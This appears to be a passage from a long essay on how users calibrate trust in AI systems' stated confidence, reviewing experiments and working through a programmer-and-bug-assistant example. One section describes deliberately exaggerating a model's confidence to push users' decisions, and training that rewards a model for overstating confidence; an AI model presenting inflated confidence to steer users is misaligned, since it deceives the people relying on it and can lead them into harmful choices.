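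The trivia players seem to have paid much less attention to stated confidence. An observer noted the reasons teams gave for revising their answers. The agents' agreement with each other accounted for 54.8% of these decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and confidence figures for only 2.2%. The players had good reason to ignore the figures, because Gor and colleagues found that when people and agents disagreed, choosing by stated confidence was hardly better than chance. For example, when one team correctly named nitrogen as the element midway between boron and fluorine, one agent agreed with 87% confidence, and the other said carbon with 93%.

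The two results conflict less than they seem to. The players could compare two agents and had seen confident agents fail, whereas Fregosi and colleagues' participants had one adviser and a label. In addition, the observer could record only what players said, and a figure of 93% might influence a player who never mentions it.

#### Confidence in oneself

People's views of their own ability can distort the comparison in either direction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested whether people who overestimate their own performance rely less on an AI system than people who judge themselves accurately. It concluded that this overestimation can hinder appropriate reliance. People who overestimate themselves set *u* too high, so they reject advice that is better than their own answer.

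People who think they know a subject don't seem to be better judges of AI answers about it. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants how well they would do on each subject without help. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to score above 50% on a subject scored 0.600 for discrimination and the others 0.579, a difference too small to count as evidence of an advantage. Calibration error was also almost the same in both groups, at about 0.29.

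*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect lasted after the system was no longer involved, and immediate feedback reduced it but did not eliminate it. A programmer who has worked with a confident-sounding assistant might therefore be too sure of a diagnosis she makes alone.

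Agreement between people and an AI system is another source of false confidence. When a trivia team's first answer was wrong, and one of its AI agents gave the same answer while the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Agreement justifies more confidence if the two sources make mistakes independently, but a question that misleads experienced players may mislead an AI agent in the same way.

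### Deciding what to do

In the photograph experiment, participants were more likely to adopt advice from systems that stated higher confidence, even though all three systems were equally accurate. The adoption rate was 40% for the underconfident system, which averaged 60% confidence, 57% for the calibrated system, which averaged 70%, and 70% for the overconfident system, which averaged 80%. Compared with participants who used the calibrated system, those with the overconfident system followed more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident system rejected more correct advice.

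Both mistakes reduced how much the AI helped. People improved their accuracy by 11.9 percentage points with the calibrated system, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one. Without help, people got about 65% of the photographs right, so the calibrated system would have brought them to roughly 77%, above the system's own 70%. This is better than the average result in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people and AI together did no better than the stronger of the two alone.

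Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't help someone who has no better answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to answer each question themselves. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Wording that matched the model's confidence made participants better at recognising doubtful answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. The programmer is in a better position, because she can trace the loop or run the tests when she doubts a diagnosis.

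#### Deciding before seeing the output

People who delegate a whole task to an AI agent must decide whether to rely on it before seeing what it will do. The trivia tournaments tested this with questions that went to whichever player or agent buzzed first. A team lost points if it answered too early and got it wrong. Between questions, a team could mute an agent for the rest of the game. One agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute the agent.

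Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them all active, and these teams got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But they muted an agent too late in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points, and too early in another 18%, by almost ten questions on average.

The same players made a different kind of mistake when they could see the agents' answers before deciding. They failed to adopt right answers in 3.9% of the cases where an agent could have helped them, and they switched from right answers to wrong ones in 1.7%. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for the players' own first answers and 59.4% for a randomly chosen agent's.

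People therefore do not always trust AI too much. Steyvers and colleagues' participants trusted it too much, but they knew little about the subjects and received no feedback. The players were experts who saw results throughout the tournament, and they leaned slightly towards doubt when they could review an answer. But when they delegated, they more often let a poor agent continue for too long.

### Warning users about miscalibration

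If people don't notice that a system is overconfident, one remedy is to tell them. Li and colleagues tried this with another 126 participants. Before the ten practice photographs, they told each person whether the system was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also showed the right answer after each practice photograph and the system's overall accuracy at the end. The participants then judged 30 more photographs without feedback, as in the first experiment.

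The table compares the two experiments. Li and colleagues measured how often people wrongly followed the system ("misuse") and how often they wrongly rejected it ("disuse").

| System's average confidence | Warning and feedback | Recognised the miscalibration | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | No | 29% | 40% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
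| 60% (underconfident) | Yes | 76% | 45% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | No | – | 57% | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | Yes | – | 59% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | No | 26% | 70% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | Yes | 74% | 46% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

After a warning, about three-quarters of people recognised that a system was miscalibrated, but they didn't make significantly better decisions. Those with the overconfident system followed wrong advice less often but also rejected right advice more often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. They reasonably trusted the system's stated confidence less, but they also trusted its answers less, even though the answers were as accurate as before. Those with the underconfident system could have benefited from relying on it more, but the warning lowered their trust too,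 and their decisions hardly changed.

A general warning has this weakness because it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong. Suppose someone warns the programmer that her assistant is overconfident, and she then checks 100 randomly chosen diagnoses. She avoids 20 wrong fixes, which saves 60*b* if a wrong fix does three times as much harm as a right one does good. But she also gives up the 80*b* she would have gained by applying the right fixes unchecked, so the warning leaves her worse off.

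The warning's wording may have added to people's distrust. Li and colleagues illustrated overconfidence with a system that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as that of the system participants were about to use. Participants received the warning and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them made people more distrustful, or whether an instruction to subtract ten points would have worked better.

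Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a different warning on 418 people in Britain. Participants rated an AI system's predictions about whether skin lesions were cancerous. For each lesion, they saw an image, a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how similar the image was to the system's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. One group was warned beforehand that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

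This warning had little effect. It changed people's ratings of individual predictions in some analyses but not in others, mainly in comparison with a group that had seen no examples. It had no significant effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers adjusted for earlier differences between participants. Knowing that a system is fragile isn't enough to work out how far to lower one's confidence in a particular prediction. Unlike Li and colleagues, who measured what people did with the advice, Ventura and colleagues measured only what people thought of the predictions.

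### Learning from results

A user who never finds out which of a system's answers were right can't learn from them how reliable it is. Suppose two assistants both say they are 90% sure of their answers, but one is right nine times in ten and the other six. Their messages could look identical, so a user could read thousands of them without discovering which assistant she has. Similarly, a driver who reads her fuel gauge but never checks the tank can't tell whether the gauge is accurate.

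She could look at how often the assistant agrees with her, which was all that participants had to go on in Li and colleagues' first experiment. But agreement is weak evidence. With three possible answers and independent mistakes, a person who is right with probability *u* and a system that is right with probability *a* will agree with probability

*ua* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *a*)/2

The first term covers cases where both are right, and the second covers cases where both choose the same wrong answer. If a person identifies 65% of the photographs correctly, she should agree with a 70% accurate system on about 5.1 photographs out of ten and with an 80% accurate one on about 5.6. Nobody could reliably notice a difference of half a photograph. If she is only guessing, *u* is one third and the formula gives one third for any value of *a*, so she can learn nothing about the system's accuracy from how often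 they agree.

Ventura and colleagues never told participants which lesions were cancerous, and they found no evidence that people's ratings became better calibrated over 15 cases. They couldn't get reliable results from the statistical models that would have tested this most directly. The particular set of cases a person saw explained about a third of the variation in how far their ratings were from the system's actual performance, and the researchers suggest that people were picking up on the quality of the predictions. But the set of cases could have explained much of this variation even if nobody had noticed any difference in quality. If everyone gave a rating of 70%, the ratings would be exactly right for a set in which 70% of the predictions were correct and 20 points too high for a set in which 50% were.

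#### Learning from confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied what people learn when they do get feedback. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and its confidence in that answer. They decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then found out whether they had won. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know or look up the answers.

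For one group, the system's confidence was a good guide throughout. Another group had ten questions like this, then five on which the system was confident and wrong, then 45 more like the first ten. After the five mistakes, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the first group. They also correctly judged whether the system was right less often (78% of the time compared with 89%), and their winnings grew more slowly. Five correct answers given with low confidence reduced people's bets by less.

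A further test varied the number of confident mistakes. A single mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets. After nine mistakes, people at first judged the system correctly only 72% of the time. They relearned how to read its confidence and reached 84% later in the game, but their bets hardly recovered, rising from 5.6 to 5.8 cents.

This caution may have been reasonable. Someone who has just seen five confident errors has good evidence that the system can fail without warning, and participants could not know that the researchers had returned it to normal. The slow recovery made them poorer in this game, but it would have protected them if the errors had come back.

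The distrust also spread from one subject to another. When the game mixed trivia with mathematics and all the confident mistakes were in one subject, bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions in that subject and by 0.53 cents on questions in the other. A programmer who has seen the assistant fail badly on timing errors might likewise start checking its diagnoses of off-by-one errors. That is sensible while she doesn't know whether the two are related, but it wastes her time if the assistant still diagnoses 90% of common bugs correctly.

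The trivia players show that feedback can also make people more discerning. When a team's two agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% by the end. Some of this improvement may have other causes, since the questions changed from round to round and weaker teams dropped out before the final games.

#### Feedback in ordinary use

None of these experiments observed people using an AI system for their own purposes. The tournaments came closest because they had real AI agents and players who wanted to win, but they were games with questions written to expose the weaknesses of people and machines. In the other experiments, participants received ready-made answers to someone else's questions, so they couldn't affect the advice by describing a problem badly, as the Oxford participants did with their medical scenarios.

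Feedback in ordinary work is also slower and less complete than in a betting game. The programmer learns that a diagnosis was wrong only if the fix visibly fails, and a wrong fix can pass her tests. The mistakes she finds also depend on which diagnoses she checks. If she checks only when the assistant hedges, she will learn much more about the accuracy of its hesitant answers than of its confident ones.

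Even with complete feedback, she would need many results. Over 20 bugs, she should expect four wrong diagnoses, two or three of them for rare bugs. That would show her that the assistant makes mistakes, but not where it makes them. And if she can't recognise a rare bug even after fixing it, after 1,000 results she will still know only that the assistant is right 80% of the time.

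## Must both the system and the user be calibrated?

sotto voce holds that calibration matters both in how an AI system presents its output and in how a user receives it. But the user acts on her own confidence, and the system's presentation matters only through its effect on her. Good reception might therefore make up for bad presentation.

Suppose the assistant sends a signal *s* with each diagnosis, which could be a percentage, a hedge or a tone of voice. The programmer turns the signal into a credence, *r*(*s*). Her credences are calibrated if, for every credence *x* that she forms,

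P(correct | *r*(*s*) = *x*) = *x*

A programmer who ignores the signal and is always 80% sure meets this condition. To get the full benefit of the signal, she needs her credence to satisfy a stricter one for every signal she receives:

*r*(*s*) = P(correct | *s*)

The programmer's credence in a diagnosis must equal the share of right diagnoses among those that come with the same signal. The signal doesn't have to be an accurate percentage, or a percentage at all. Suppose the assistant shows a green light for common bugs, where 90% of its diagnoses are right, and an amber light for rare bugs, where 40% are right. A programmer who reads green as 90% and amber as 40% satisfies the equation.

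### The four combinations

The table applies this to the 1,000 bugs at decision thresholds of 60%, 75% and 95%, where a wrong fix does 1.5, 3 and 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. The gains are relative to checking every diagnosis.

| Presentation | Reception | Stated confidence (common / rare) | User's credence (common / rare) | Brier score | Gain at 60% | Gain at 75% | Gain at 95% |
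|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Calibrated | 90% / 40% | 90% / 40% | 0.12 | 600*b* | 480*b* | 0 |
| Calibrated | Miscalibrated | 90% / 40% | 99% / 99% | 0.196 | 500*b* | 200*b* | −3,000*b* |
| Miscalibrated | Calibrated | 99% / 70% | 90% / 40% | 0.12 | 600*b* | 480*b* | 0 |
| Miscalibrated | Miscalibrated | 99% / 70% | 99% / 70% | 0.144 | 500*b* | 480*b* | −800*b* |
| Calibrated but flat | Calibrated | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 0.16 | 500*b* | 200*b* | 0 |

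In the second row, the assistant's figures are perfect, but a hurried programmer ignores them and is 99% sure of everything. She does no better than she would with an assistant whose figure was always 99%.

In the third row, the assistant overstates its confidence, but the programmer has learned that "99%" means 90% and "70%" means 40%. She loses nothing, because the assistant still gives the two kinds of bug different figures, which she can translate. Her translation would still work if the mix of bugs changed, but it would fail if a new version of the assistant attached different figures to the same diagnoses.

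If she takes the overstated figures at face value (fourth row), her Brier score is 0.144, better than the 0.16 she would get from the calibrated assistant that always states 80%. Expected calibration error ranks the two assistants the other way round, at about 13 percentage points for the overstating assistant and zero for the calibrated one. The rankings differ because the Brier score also takes resolution into account, and the overstated figures separate common bugs from rare ones.

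At a threshold of 75%, she makes the right decisions with these figures, because 99% is above the threshold and 70% is below it. At 60%, she also applies the fixes for rare bugs, which leaves her 100*b* worse off. At 95%, she applies the fixes for common bugs when she should check them, and would have been better off with the flat 80%. The overstated figures lead her to wrong decisions only when her threshold is between 40% and 70% or between 90% and 99%.

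The claim that both the system and the user must be calibrated is too strong. The user's credence has to match the frequency of correct answers. For that, she needs a signal that varies with the chance that an answer is correct and a way to interpret it. But few users can work out from a system's confidence figures how often it is right. In the photograph experiment by Li and colleagues, most people with a miscalibrated system did not recognise that it was miscalibrated. Users like these take the figures roughly at face value, so a miscalibrated system usually leaves them miscalibrated too.

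### What a flat signal leaves out

A user who interprets stated confidence well can't make up for a system that always states the same confidence. If the assistant states 99% for every bug, *r*(*s*) has only one value, and even the best choice, 80%, doesn't help the programmer tell which diagnoses are wrong.

She can get that information elsewhere. Take again the experienced programmer who recognises half of the rare bugs. She can be 40% sure of those 100 diagnoses and about 84% sure of the other 900. At the 75% threshold she applies those 900 fixes, of which 760 are right, and gains

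760*b* − 140 × 3*b* = 340*b*

This is less than the 480*b* she could gain from an assistant that distinguished the two kinds of bug for her, but more than the 200*b* she could gain from the flat signal alone.

A quick test can help even if she recognises none of the rare bugs. Suppose every right fix passes the test and half of the wrong ones do. Of the 900 fixes that pass, 800 are right, so she should be about 89% sure of each. Applying them gains 500*b*, minus the time it takes to run 1,000 tests. In both cases, the information that varies from bug to bug comes from her knowledge or the test, not from the assistant's tone.

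### Overstating confidence on purpose

If users misread signals in a predictable way, a developer could choose a signal that leads them to the right decision when they misread it. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this on four tasks. Participants had to name the period of a painting, identify the city in a photograph, detect sarcasm in online comments, or judge from census data whether someone had a high income. Each question had two possible answers. Participants moved a pointer along a scale to show their answer and their confidence, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move the pointer again.

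The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, so it was roughly calibrated and less confident on harder questions. People changed their response on only about half of the questions. The researchers trained a model on these data to predict whether a person would respond to advice and by how much. They then used the model to find how to distort the advice's confidence to improve people's final answers the most. The distortion never changed which answer the advice recommended, but it made even low-confidence advice look fairly confident.

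The researchers then recruited 50 Americans for each task and randomly gave them either the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration improved people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. It also raised accuracy in Britain, by 8.5 percentage points for the paintings and 1.7 points for the cities.

A simple model in the paper shows how this can happen. Suppose a bug has two possible causes. The programmer picks the right one 75% of the time and the assistant 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the assistant is right four times for every three she is. But she switches to the assistant's answer only if its stated confidence exceeds hers by more than ten points, so she keeps her own answer when it accurately states 80%. If it overstates its confidence as 86%, she switches and is right more often.

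The exaggeration can do harm that the experiment could not detect. If the programmer adopts the 86% along with the diagnosis, she will be much too sure of it, since the assistant is right in only 57% of their disagreements. If she applies fixes unchecked when she is at least 75% sure of them, she will apply this one when she should check it. Participants in the experiment had to choose between two answers and could not check either, so they could benefit from a push towards the better answer without being harmed by the false confidence.

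Vodrahalli and colleagues also report an increase in people's confidence in right answers minus their confidence in wrong ones. But this measure favours extreme confidence, as does simple distance from the truth, which Dunn criticised. A higher score therefore doesn't show that people's confidence became more accurate.

The result seems to conflict with that of Li and colleagues, who found that an overconfident system helped people less than a calibrated one. A likely explanation is that the experiments differed in how much more accurate the advice was than people alone. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the system was only about five percentage points more accurate, so pushing people towards its advice could help only a little. In the painting task, the advice was right 90% of the time and people alone only 64%. The simulations by Vodrahalli and colleagues are consistent with this explanation,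 with predicted gains of 0.7 percentage points when the advice was 75% accurate and 3.1 points when it was 85% accurate.

The instructions may also have contributed. The researchers told participants that the advice was about 80% accurate, which understated its accuracy for the paintings and the cities (87%). For these tasks, the exaggeration may have partly corrected for the low figure.

Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use. They did not test experts, or people who could adapt to the system over time. A programmer who saw how often "99%" diagnoses were wrong might start to discount them, and the developer would then have to exaggerate more to get the same effect.

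### When calibrated confidence misleads

A user's own knowledge can make up for a flat signal, but it can also make a calibrated signal harder to use. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a system's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still lead a sensible user to the wrong decisions when she combines it with her own confidence.

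The table adapts an example from their proof, with invented figures. The programmer looks at each of 600 diagnoses and rates her confidence in it as low, medium or high. She then sees the assistant's stated confidence. Each cell shows how many diagnoses out of 100 are right, and a dash marks a combination that never occurs.

| Her own confidence | Assistant states 50% | Assistant states 60% | Assistant states 90% |
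|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30 | – | – |
| Medium | 30 | 90 | – |
| High | 90 | 30 | 90 |

The assistant is perfectly calibrated. It states 50% confidence in 300 diagnoses, and 150 of them are right. Its other two confidence levels also match its accuracy exactly. The programmer's confidence is informative too. When it is low, 30% of the diagnoses are right, compared with 60% when it is medium and 70% when it is high.

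At a threshold of 75%, she should apply the fixes in the three cells with 90 right diagnoses. She gains 90*b* − 10 × 3*b* = 60*b* from each, or 180*b* in total. But when the assistant states 60%, this means applying the fix if her own confidence is medium and checking it if her confidence is high, so she would have to become more cautious as she became more confident.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person won't do this. If she would apply a fix at some combination of the two confidences, she would also apply it if either were higher. Under that assumption, her best policy is to apply a fix only when her own confidence is high and the assistant states 90%, which gains her 60*b*, a third of what was possible. Any policy that adds another good cell also adds the bad one where her confidence is high and the assistant states 60%, and she loses 180*b* there.

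A critic could object to calling this rational, because a programmer who knew the table would follow it. But the programmer is unlikely to discover a pattern that runs against common sense. The pattern is also less strange than it looks, because a bug that seems familiar to her but makes the assistant hesitate might be a rare bug that resembles a common one.

The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and not how often they occur. Better calibration would not rule them out, however. They can arise even when the assistant's confidence equals the true probability given everything it can see, because the programmer can see things that the assistant can't. If *k* stands for what she knows herself, her credence should be

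*r*(*s*, *k*) = P(correct | *s*, *k*)

and a calibrated signal gives her only P(correct | *s*). Tang's second condition for justified credence makes a similar demand, since *s* and *k* together form a more inclusive ground than *s* alone.

#### The alignment condition

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose that a system's confidence should be *aligned* with its user's. For any two cases in which neither confidence is lower in the second than in the first (*k* ≤ *k*′ and *s* ≤ *s*′),

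P(correct | *s*, *k*) ≤ P(correct | *s*′, *k*′)

If this condition holds, at least one of the best possible policies follows the common-sense rule. If it holds only approximately, the loss is limited. In the bug example, with a threshold of 75%, the paper's bound on this loss is 5.5α*b* per diagnosis, where α measures how badly the condition fails. With an α of 0.02, she would lose at most 0.11*b* per diagnosis.

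Alignment doesn't imply calibration, because it concerns only the order of the chances. An assistant that states 99% confidence on common bugs and 70% on rare ones could be perfectly aligned with its user even if those percentages were inaccurate.

One way to get both is to make the system multicalibrated over groups defined by the user's confidence. The assistant would first ask the programmer how plausible she finds the diagnosis. When her confidence was high, it would replace its 60% with 30% and its 50% with 90%. She could then take its figure at face value and get the full 180*b*. She would have to not adjust the figure for her own confidence, because the assistant would already have done so.

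#### Evidence for alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the problem in data from 471 Americans who had done the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People raised their confidence when the system's was higher, whatever they had thought beforehand, as the common-sense rule predicts. Identifying cities was the only task on which the system was close to aligned, and the only one on which people with the system did better than the system alone. Four tasks are too few to show that alignment made the difference, and the researchers ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

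*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment that varied alignment directly. In it, 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black, and stated how confident they were that it was red. The player then saw an AI system's confidence that it was red and could revise the guess.

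The system was perfectly calibrated by design, and the researchers controlled alignment through the cards they showed. One group saw misleading samples, which tended to contain too few red cards when the pile had more than the system's figure suggested, and too many when it had fewer. So for a given figure, these players were more confident of red when red was less likely. A second group saw fair samples, and a third saw samples that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the system's figure.

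Players whose first guess was the less likely colour switched to the more likely one at least 15 percentage points more often in the second and third groups than in the first. This is a large difference for systems with the same calibration. But the researchers created it by changing the cards people saw, so the groups differed in the quality of their own evidence as well as in alignment. The analysis adjusts for whether a player's first guess was good, but this may not fully account for the difference in evidence.

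A fourth group provides a cleaner comparison. Its players saw the same misleading samples as the first group, but the researchers had adjusted the system's figures by multicalibration. The adjustment cut the largest violation of alignment from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved players' final choices by about 2 percentage points. The evidence for the improvement was strong when the first guess had been good and weak when it had been bad. Alignment therefore seems to matter, but the one practical method tested for improving it helped only a little.

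Alignment may also make it easier to learn from experience. Suppose a programmer has three levels of confidence and an assistant can state any whole percentage from 0 to 100. She may have to learn separately what to do in each of the 303 combinations, but with alignment she needs only three thresholds, one for each level of her own confidence. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) quantify this in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* using *regret*, the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy. With *m* levels of human confidence, *n* levels of system confidence and *T* decisions, regret in the worst case grows at least in proportion to √(*mnT*). Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps it to the order of √(*mT* log *T*), which doesn't depend on *n*.

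In tests on data from the earlier studies, a learner that assumed perfect alignment could still do better than one that didn't, if a weaker form of alignment held. The analysis assumes the user always finds out what the right decision was. A programmer whose tests miss some wrong fixes would learn more slowly.

### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

So far the signal has been a single number, but an assistant's answer may be a page long and contain twenty claims, some hedged and some not. To handle such answers, Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a language model *linguistically calibrated* for a reader if its text lets that reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions. Their *reader function* takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. It is a version of *r*(*s*) in which the signal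 is the whole text.

Whether an answer is calibrated depends on both its wording and how the reader interprets it. If one reader takes "I'm fairly sure" to mean 90% and another takes it to mean 60%, the same answer can be calibrated for one and not the other.

Band and colleagues turned the definition into a training method with two steps, which they applied to Llama 2 7B, a small open model:

1. They had the model write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model combined these into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. Training on the combined paragraphs taught the first model to express doubt.
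2. They gave the model's paragraphs to a simulated reader, which assigned probabilities to the answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, which is a strictly proper score.

The trained model wrote, for example, that it was 75% confident that the engineer Rory Byrne had been a chief designer for Formula One teams such as Ferrari and McLaren. Forecasts based on its paragraphs were much better calibrated than, and at least about as accurate as, forecasts based on paragraphs from a version trained only to be accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The forecasts also covered a wide range of probabilities, so the calibration did not come from giving every question the same average probability.

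The experiment tests only part of what happens when people read AI answers. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, so the problem that Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe could not occur. Many of the model's confidence statements were also percentages, which are easier to interpret than hedges.

Training a model to meet the definition can also make it overstate its confidence. Suppose readers deduct ten percentage points from a machine's stated confidence. Training with an accurate simulation of these readers would reward the model for writing "90%" when the chance was 80%, because these readers would then arrive at 80%. The model would be linguistically calibrated for them by overstating its confidence, much as in the experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues. But a reader who took the figure literally would be ten points too confident.

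### When two errors cancel out

Errors in presentation and reception can also cancel out by accident. Suppose an assistant states 90% confidence in every diagnosis and is right 80% of the time. Dora dislikes machines and deducts ten percentage points from any confidence they state, so she is 80% sure of each diagnosis. Erin is also 80% sure, but because she has kept a record of 200 diagnoses and found that 160 were right. If Dora and Erin have the same threshold for acting, they make the same decisions.

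If warrant depended only on whether a user's credence matched the frequency, Dora's reliance would be as well warranted as Erin's. sotto voce remarks that a user who trusts too much makes the joint process less reliable. By the same reasoning, if the person and the assistant together form the process, their errors can offset each other, and the process can be calibrated even though neither part is.

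Dora's habit is perfectly calibrated if we describe it as "being 80% sure when this assistant states 90%", but not if we describe it as "deducting ten points from whatever a machine tells her", which would make her underconfident about every calibrated machine she used. This is the generality problem again. Dunn's requirement that calibration hold in similar circumstances gives a reason to prefer the broader description, because Dora could easily have chosen a calibrated assistant, and her credences would then have been wrong. Her habit works by luck, as does that of Buijsman's Fortuna, who assumes that yellow buildings are barns.

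Dora also has no good reason for the deduction. If she had liked machines, she would have accepted the 90% on just as little evidence. Warranted reliance depends partly on the user's grounds, so her reliance is not warranted, even though her credence is exactly right. It is right by luck, and it will stay right as long as neither she nor the assistant changes.

A strict reliabilist could reply that this requires Dora to have reasons, which Goldman's theory doesn't. That reply works better for a faculty such as eyesight, which stays much the same for years, than for a match between a person's prejudice and an AI product. Ferrario and colleagues treat the past success of a person and an AI system working together as evidence that their interaction is reliable, but point out that little is known about how stable such success is when the system is updated or the person learns. They want reports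 on human-AI teams to cover this stability. A customer who accepted Dora's work because of her good record with the assistant would have little reason to expect that record to continue after an update.

### Who should correct a mismatch?

A developer is usually better placed than a user to correct the signal itself. It can test the assistant on thousands of solved bugs, and one correction helps everyone who uses the product. If developers leave correction to users, each user has to work out what the signal means for every system and version.

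Users have to account for information the developer doesn't have. The programmer may know that she works on parallel code, that a colleague changed the library yesterday, or that a wrong fix would be disastrous. The first two facts should change her credence, and the third should change her threshold. A developer could ask users for some of this information and adjust the figures, as multicalibration over users' confidence requires, but it can't ask for everything.

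Whether developers should also correct for users' psychology is more controversial. Li and colleagues ask whether the industry should ban any manipulation of an AI system's stated confidence or allow it when the aim is to improve people's decisions. They warn that the same technique could lead users into choices that harm them, especially when the stakes are high or someone else stands to gain. A company that earned money each time a user accepted its assistant's advice would have a reason to exaggerate the assistant's confidence well beyond what helped the user.

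Users also make different errors, so a figure inflated to move a stubborn programmer will make a trusting one overconfident. If people give the assistant too little weight, the developer can instead tell them how often it is right and how often people like them are right on the same sort of bug. This information is true and doesn't mislead those who already read the figures correctly. It may not work as well as exaggeration, and Vodrahalli and colleagues didn't compare the two.

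Correcting the assistant's overconfidence can do harm if users don't know about the change. Suppose the developer updates the assistant so that it now states 80% for the same diagnoses. Dora will be only 70% sure of them. Erin may make the same mistake if nobody tells her about the update, since she learned from good evidence that the assistant's stated confidence was ten points too high. With a threshold of 75%, both would start checking every diagnosis and lose the 200*b* they used to gain from each 1,000 bugs.

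## What gives a user grounds to trust a system

Dora and Erin are equally sure of the assistant's diagnoses, but only Erin's confidence comes from good evidence. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues proposed that a person's trust in an AI system is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define both trust and trustworthiness relative to a "contract", meaning something particular that the system is supposed to do, such as diagnosing 80% of a company's bugs correctly. The system is trustworthy if it can keep the contract.

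Suppose Fay and Gus are both 80% sure of each bug diagnosis an AI assistant gives. Fay has seen a test in which it correctly diagnosed 800 of 1,000 bugs whose causes were already known. Gus has seen no results, but he likes its clear paragraphs and correct terminology. If the assistant wrote equally well but diagnosed only half of the bugs correctly, the test would show about 500 right answers and Fay would be about 50% sure, but Gus would still be 80% sure. Only Fay's trust is warranted, because it depends on the assistant's accuracy.

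Gus could reply that better assistants tend to write better. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their experiment varied the explanations of a single model, so it doesn't show whether good prose is a sign of a good model.

Under this definition, bad luck can make trust unwarranted. Suppose the assistant's training data included the 1,000 bugs and their solutions, so that the test made a poor assistant look good. The assistant isn't trustworthy, so its trustworthiness can't have caused Fay's trust. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even though she checked what she could. Someone who thinks warrant depends on a person's grounds would say she relied reasonably on a bad assistant.

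### Looking inside the system

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish between trust gained by seeing how a system reasons and trust gained by seeing how it behaves. Many people regard the first as the better foundation. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes a tool that measures how much each piece of information contributed to a program's output. The program had classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as low-income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into that class. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin.

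This reassures a user only if the tool describes the program accurately. The tool might be biased or miss something important, and checking it with a second tool raises the same doubt about the second. Durán and Pozzi call this the *transparency regress*. They think it can end either at a tool that people can check for themselves or at one they accept on faith. People could also test the tool on simple programs whose workings they already know. But then they would be trusting it because of its record of success, which is the kind of evidence that looking inside the program was supposed to replace.

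An accurate explanation can also fail to give a user enough grounds for trust. Suppose a doctor learns that a program classified a mole as melanoma because the mole is asymmetrical and more than 6 mm wide. She knows what the program responded to, but she doesn't yet know whether the classification is right.

### Four sources of evidence

Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism relies on evidence from outside the mechanism. It asks more of people than Goldman did. As Schmidt and Blatt explain, it also requires them to give reasons for thinking that the process is reliable. Norman and Truetemp, who have reliable powers but no reason to think so, would fail this requirement. Durán and Formanek name four sources of such reasons:

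- *Verification and validation.* Verification checks that software does what its designers specified, and validation checks its results against the world. A company can validate a coding assistant by giving it bugs that programmers have already solved.
- *Robustness analysis.* This checks whether a result survives changes that shouldn't affect it. If renaming the variables in a function changes the diagnosis, the diagnosis depended on something irrelevant.
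- *A record of use.* This includes failures as well as successes.
- *Expert knowledge.* People who understand such systems can judge whether the tests were suitable and where the system is likely to fail.

Each source has gaps that the others may fill. The programmer can apply a validation test to her own bug only if its results separate common bugs from rare ones. A record of use makes the assistant look better than it is if wrong fixes pass the tests and nobody notices. Schmidt and Blatt also point to a worry that the four sources are inadequate when people deliberately try to make a system fail, since its past record is little evidence of how it will handle new attacks.

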